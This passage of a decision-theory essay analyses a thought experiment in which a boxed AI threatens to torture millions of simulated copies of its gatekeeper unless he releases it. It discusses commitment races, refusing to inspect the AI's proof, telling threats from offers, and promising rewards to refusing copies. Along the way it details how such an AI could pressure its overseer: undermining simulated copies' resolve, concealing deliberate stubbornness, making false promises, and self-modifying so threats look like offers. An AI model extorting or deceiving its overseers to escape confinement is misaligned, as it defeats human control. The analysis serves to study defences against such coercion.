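Unfortunately, an impartial gatekeeper should yield to an AI that threatens everyone, since refusing can't deter it. There are therefore two stable arrangements: either gatekeepers refuse and the AI doesn't bother to threaten them, or the AI threatens everyone and gatekeepers yield. Each side wants to convince the other that it can't change its policy, and if both succeed, the copies suffer and the AI stays confined.

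Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this as a general danger for agents who choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents gain by making threats and give in to credible ones, so each wants to commit first, perhaps before thinking carefully. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out his steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, likewise warns that credible commitments could lock several parties into incompatible demands.

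*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, proposes that each side commit before looking at the other's commitment, and punish excessive demands in proportion. If two parties each claim 51 per cent of a pie, the penalties leave them with 47 per cent each, a small loss. This is of little use to Dave, because the AI is either released or it isn't, and there is no middle demand on which the two sides could nearly agree.

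The post's author later found a possible flaw in the proposal. A party could improve its policy by adding an exception for opponents that had made themselves immovable without knowing about the exception. The party would then avoid a pointless fight, apparently without encouraging anyone to become immovable. But if others reason the same way, becoming immovable is advantageous after all.

A reader of *The Blackmail Equation* wanted the countess to have a similar exception. She would yield only to people who would blackmail her even if she were certain to refuse, and only if nobody had made them that way to exploit the exception. This policy would be ideal for an impartial Dave, who would lose nothing to AIs that respond to incentives and 1,000,000 instead of 5,000,000 to those that don't. But to apply it, he would have to know why the AI is stubborn, and an AI that had deliberately made itself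 stubborn would want to hide this. For this reason, a commenter on the 2025 post suggested treating all stubborn opponents with suspicion.

### Refusing to inspect the proof

The baron's tactic also requires the countess to believe in his commitment. Wei Dai asked why a human or an AI would bother to check an opponent's commitment when it would be better off if the opponent couldn't make one. If the AI offers Dave a proof that it will carry out its threat, he can decline to read it. He probably couldn't follow the proof, and even if he could, the AI might have hidden a mistake that he wasn't clever enough to find.

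Someone replied that the AI could have committed itself to carrying out the threat against anyone who refuses to inspect its code. Wei Dai said he would inspect the code if he believed that, but asked how he would come to believe it rather than believe that the AI had made no such commitment. A gatekeeper who hasn't inspected the code has only the AI's word for what happens to people who refuse.

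Whether Dave should check the AI's commitment depends on whether the AI would bind itself even if he wasn't going to check. Suppose he would yield if he verified the commitment and refuse if he hadn't checked. If the AI has bound itself whatever he does, checking is better for an impartial gatekeeper, since he loses 1,000,000 instead of 5,000,000. If the AI binds itself only when it expects people to check, he loses nothing by having a policy of not checking. In intermediate cases, he should decline to check if the AI is less than a fifth as likely to bind itself against someone who won't check as against someone who will. Wei Dai's question therefore has the same answer as the question of whether to refuse at all.

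Armstrong stipulates that Dave already knows from the AI's design principles that it keeps its word, so Dave cannot use this defence. A gatekeeper who wanted to keep the defence would have to avoid learning this before going on duty.

### People like Dave who would yield

The AI could try the tactic suggested in reply to Yudkowsky and simulate people very like Dave who would give in. Under Armstrong's version of the threat, they would not be tortured, because they would agree to release the AI. If the AI instead tortured them because Dave refused, they would be hostages, and Dave's policy of refusal can cover threats against hostages as well as copies.

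The simulated copies could do more damage to a personal gatekeeper's confidence. Suppose all five million remember adopting the policy, but the AI has weakened their resolve so that they always feel tempted to yield when they hear the threat. The original feels tempted one time in 100. If Dave then feels tempted, the odds that he is simulated are 500 million to one, up from five million to one. His expected loss from releasing the AI falls to 0.002, while his expected loss from refusing stays at about 1. If he follows CDT, feeling tempted therefore gives him a much stronger reason to yield.

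The weaker versions can't release the AI, however, so the AI gains only if the original wavers and can still act on his doubts. If he gave his release key to a colleague before the conversation, how tempted he feels makes no difference. A policy that exists only in his head is more vulnerable, because the person who has to apply it may conclude that he isn't the person who adopted it.

### Telling a threat from an offer

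A gatekeeper who refused every proposal that came with conditions would also turn down good bargains. One participant in Yudkowsky's workshop summed up the likely solution as "respond to offers, not to threats". Wei Dai thought it was obviously right to ignore blackmail and accept trades that benefit both sides, but he didn't know how to derive the rule. The difference between an offer and a threat is surprisingly hard to define.

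Armstrong tested one natural definition of blackmail in a comic story about the same baron and countess, but the definition also covers a great deal of ordinary haggling. It defines blackmail as a course of action that is bad for the blackmailer in itself, makes sense only because it pushes the victim into doing something the blackmailer wants, and is something the victim would prefer he couldn't do. Threatening to publish love letters fits. But the countess also owns the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, and the baron plans to buy the right one, which is useless to him, and sell it to her at a high price. His plan fits the definition too, since she would rather have bought the sandal herself. So does his resolve to accept no less than 20 pieces of silver for a sandal that cost him 19.98.

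Nesov, in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, traces the trouble to the idea of a default. In blackmail, both of the victim's options are worse for him than if the blackmailer had done nothing, whereas in trade they are better. But by the time Dave has to choose, the AI has already spoken, so the default is no longer possible, and it isn't clear why something impossible should matter. It can also be unclear what the default is. One reader imagined a man who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000. This is an offer if the default is that he walks past, but extortion if the default is that he does what any decent person would do. Nesov suspects that "blackmail" is just the feeling people have when their minds recommend not cooperating, for reasons they can't yet spell out.

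His readers proposed two tests that are easier to apply:

- What would the other party do if he thought you couldn't respond to incentives? An AI that would leave the copies alone in that case is making a threat.
- Would you want people like him to seek you out? People want traders to choose them and want blackmailers to choose someone else.

The boxed AI's message fails both tests on the standard numbers, since it has no other use for the torture and every gatekeeper would have preferred not to hear from it. A harder case came up under Armstrong's original post, in which an AI creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and offers to stop in exchange for something. If it began in order to extort a concession, Dave should refuse. If it enjoys torturing people and would have done it anyway, then stopping is a real benefit to them, and he should consider what it asks for in return. But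 Dave can't see the AI's motive. An AI could also change itself to enjoy torture, which would make its threats look like offers.

Vice's version of the threat promises euphoria to the beings who open the box, and the second test gives different results for it depending on the gatekeeper. A personal gatekeeper who knows he is the original gets nothing from the promise and would rather the AI had left him alone. But if five million simulated people each received a reward as good as the torture is bad, an impartial gatekeeper who believed the promise would gain 4,000,000 overall by opening the box. He would want such an AI to find him, so his policy shouldn't stop him from accepting. A policy of refusing only threats doesn't protect against an AI that makes generous false promises.

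### Holding to the policy

People can't bind themselves just by deciding to. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, which could have ended badly if she had been able to bind herself to anything she liked. He also says that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned about the idea, and was later glad that he couldn't really do it. Dave might also be glad that he can't bind himself if the AI turned out to threaten everyone, but this makes his policy a weaker deterrent.

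A policy of refusal can leave an impartial gatekeeper worse off than a policy of yielding if his chance of giving in is small but still high enough for the AI to threaten him. Suppose he would refuse 99 times in 100, and c is 0.001, so the AI threatens anyone whose chance of yielding is above one in 1,000. His expected badness is then 0.99 × 5,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 4,960,000, compared with 1,000,000 for a known yielder and zero for someone completely reliable. Against an AI with a sharp threshold like this, nearly all of the policy's value comes from the last one per cent of reliability.

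A small chance of giving in matters more when the attempts are repeated. In Eve's case, as Arntzenius and colleagues note, binding fails if it leaves her even one chance in ten million of accepting each later piece, since over infinitely many offers she would almost certainly accept infinitely many. Dave faces a finite number of threats, but if he has a 1 per cent chance of yielding to each, the AI has a 63 per cent chance of getting out within a hundred attempts. He can protect himself by ending the conversation after the first threat, or by arranging that he can't release the AI without the help of someone who hasn't heard the threat.

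### Promising to reward copies that refuse

The commenter who wanted Dave to run his own copies of himself later and reward those that refuse called them "defensive simulations". If the rewards were certain and as good as the torture is bad, more than four million copies would be enough.

In practice, Dave can't be certain that he will ever build the friendly superintelligence that would run them, or that he will keep his promise if he does. Let k be the chance that he does both, and M the number of copies he would then run. If Dave believes the AI, a thirder should refuse when

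kM > N − R/T = 4,000,000.

With k = 0.001, he would have to promise more than four billion copies. The commenter imagined using a significant fraction of a galaxy's resources, and a promise that large can make up for a very small k.

A halfer can't make up for it this way, because promising more copies doesn't make him more confident that the promise will be kept. Suppose M is so large that, if Dave keeps his promise, almost everyone hearing the threat is a rewarded copy. A halfer's expected badness is then about (1 − k) − k for refusing and 0.2 × (1 − k) for releasing the AI, so he should refuse only if k is above 4/9 (about 44 per cent). Few gatekeepers could be that confident of building a friendly superintelligence.

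The commenter noted that the defence fails for people who think that no amount of happiness makes up for torture. The defence is also weaker for people who think that making up for torture takes a lot of happiness. If the reward is only a hundredth as good as the torture is bad, the thirder needs 100 times as many copies, and the halfer's threshold for k rises to nearly 99 per cent.

Both face a further difficulty. If Dave releases a hostile AI, he will presumably never get the chance to build a friendly one, so the rewarded copies exist only if the original Dave refuses. If Dave is sure he will refuse, he can expect that many of the people hearing the threat are rewarded copies, which supports refusing. If he is sure he will yield, he must conclude there are none, which supports yielding. Under CDT, the promise therefore makes refusing a stable choice but does not make yielding unstable.

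The gatekeeper also has to keep his promise after the danger has passed. Once the original has refused and the AI is safely confined, running billions of simulations of the conversation uses resources and gains him nothing he needs. A gatekeeper who follows CDT would then have no reason to keep his word unless he cared about giving the copies good lives for their own sake. Like the policy of refusal, the promise works for him only if he has bound himself to keep it.
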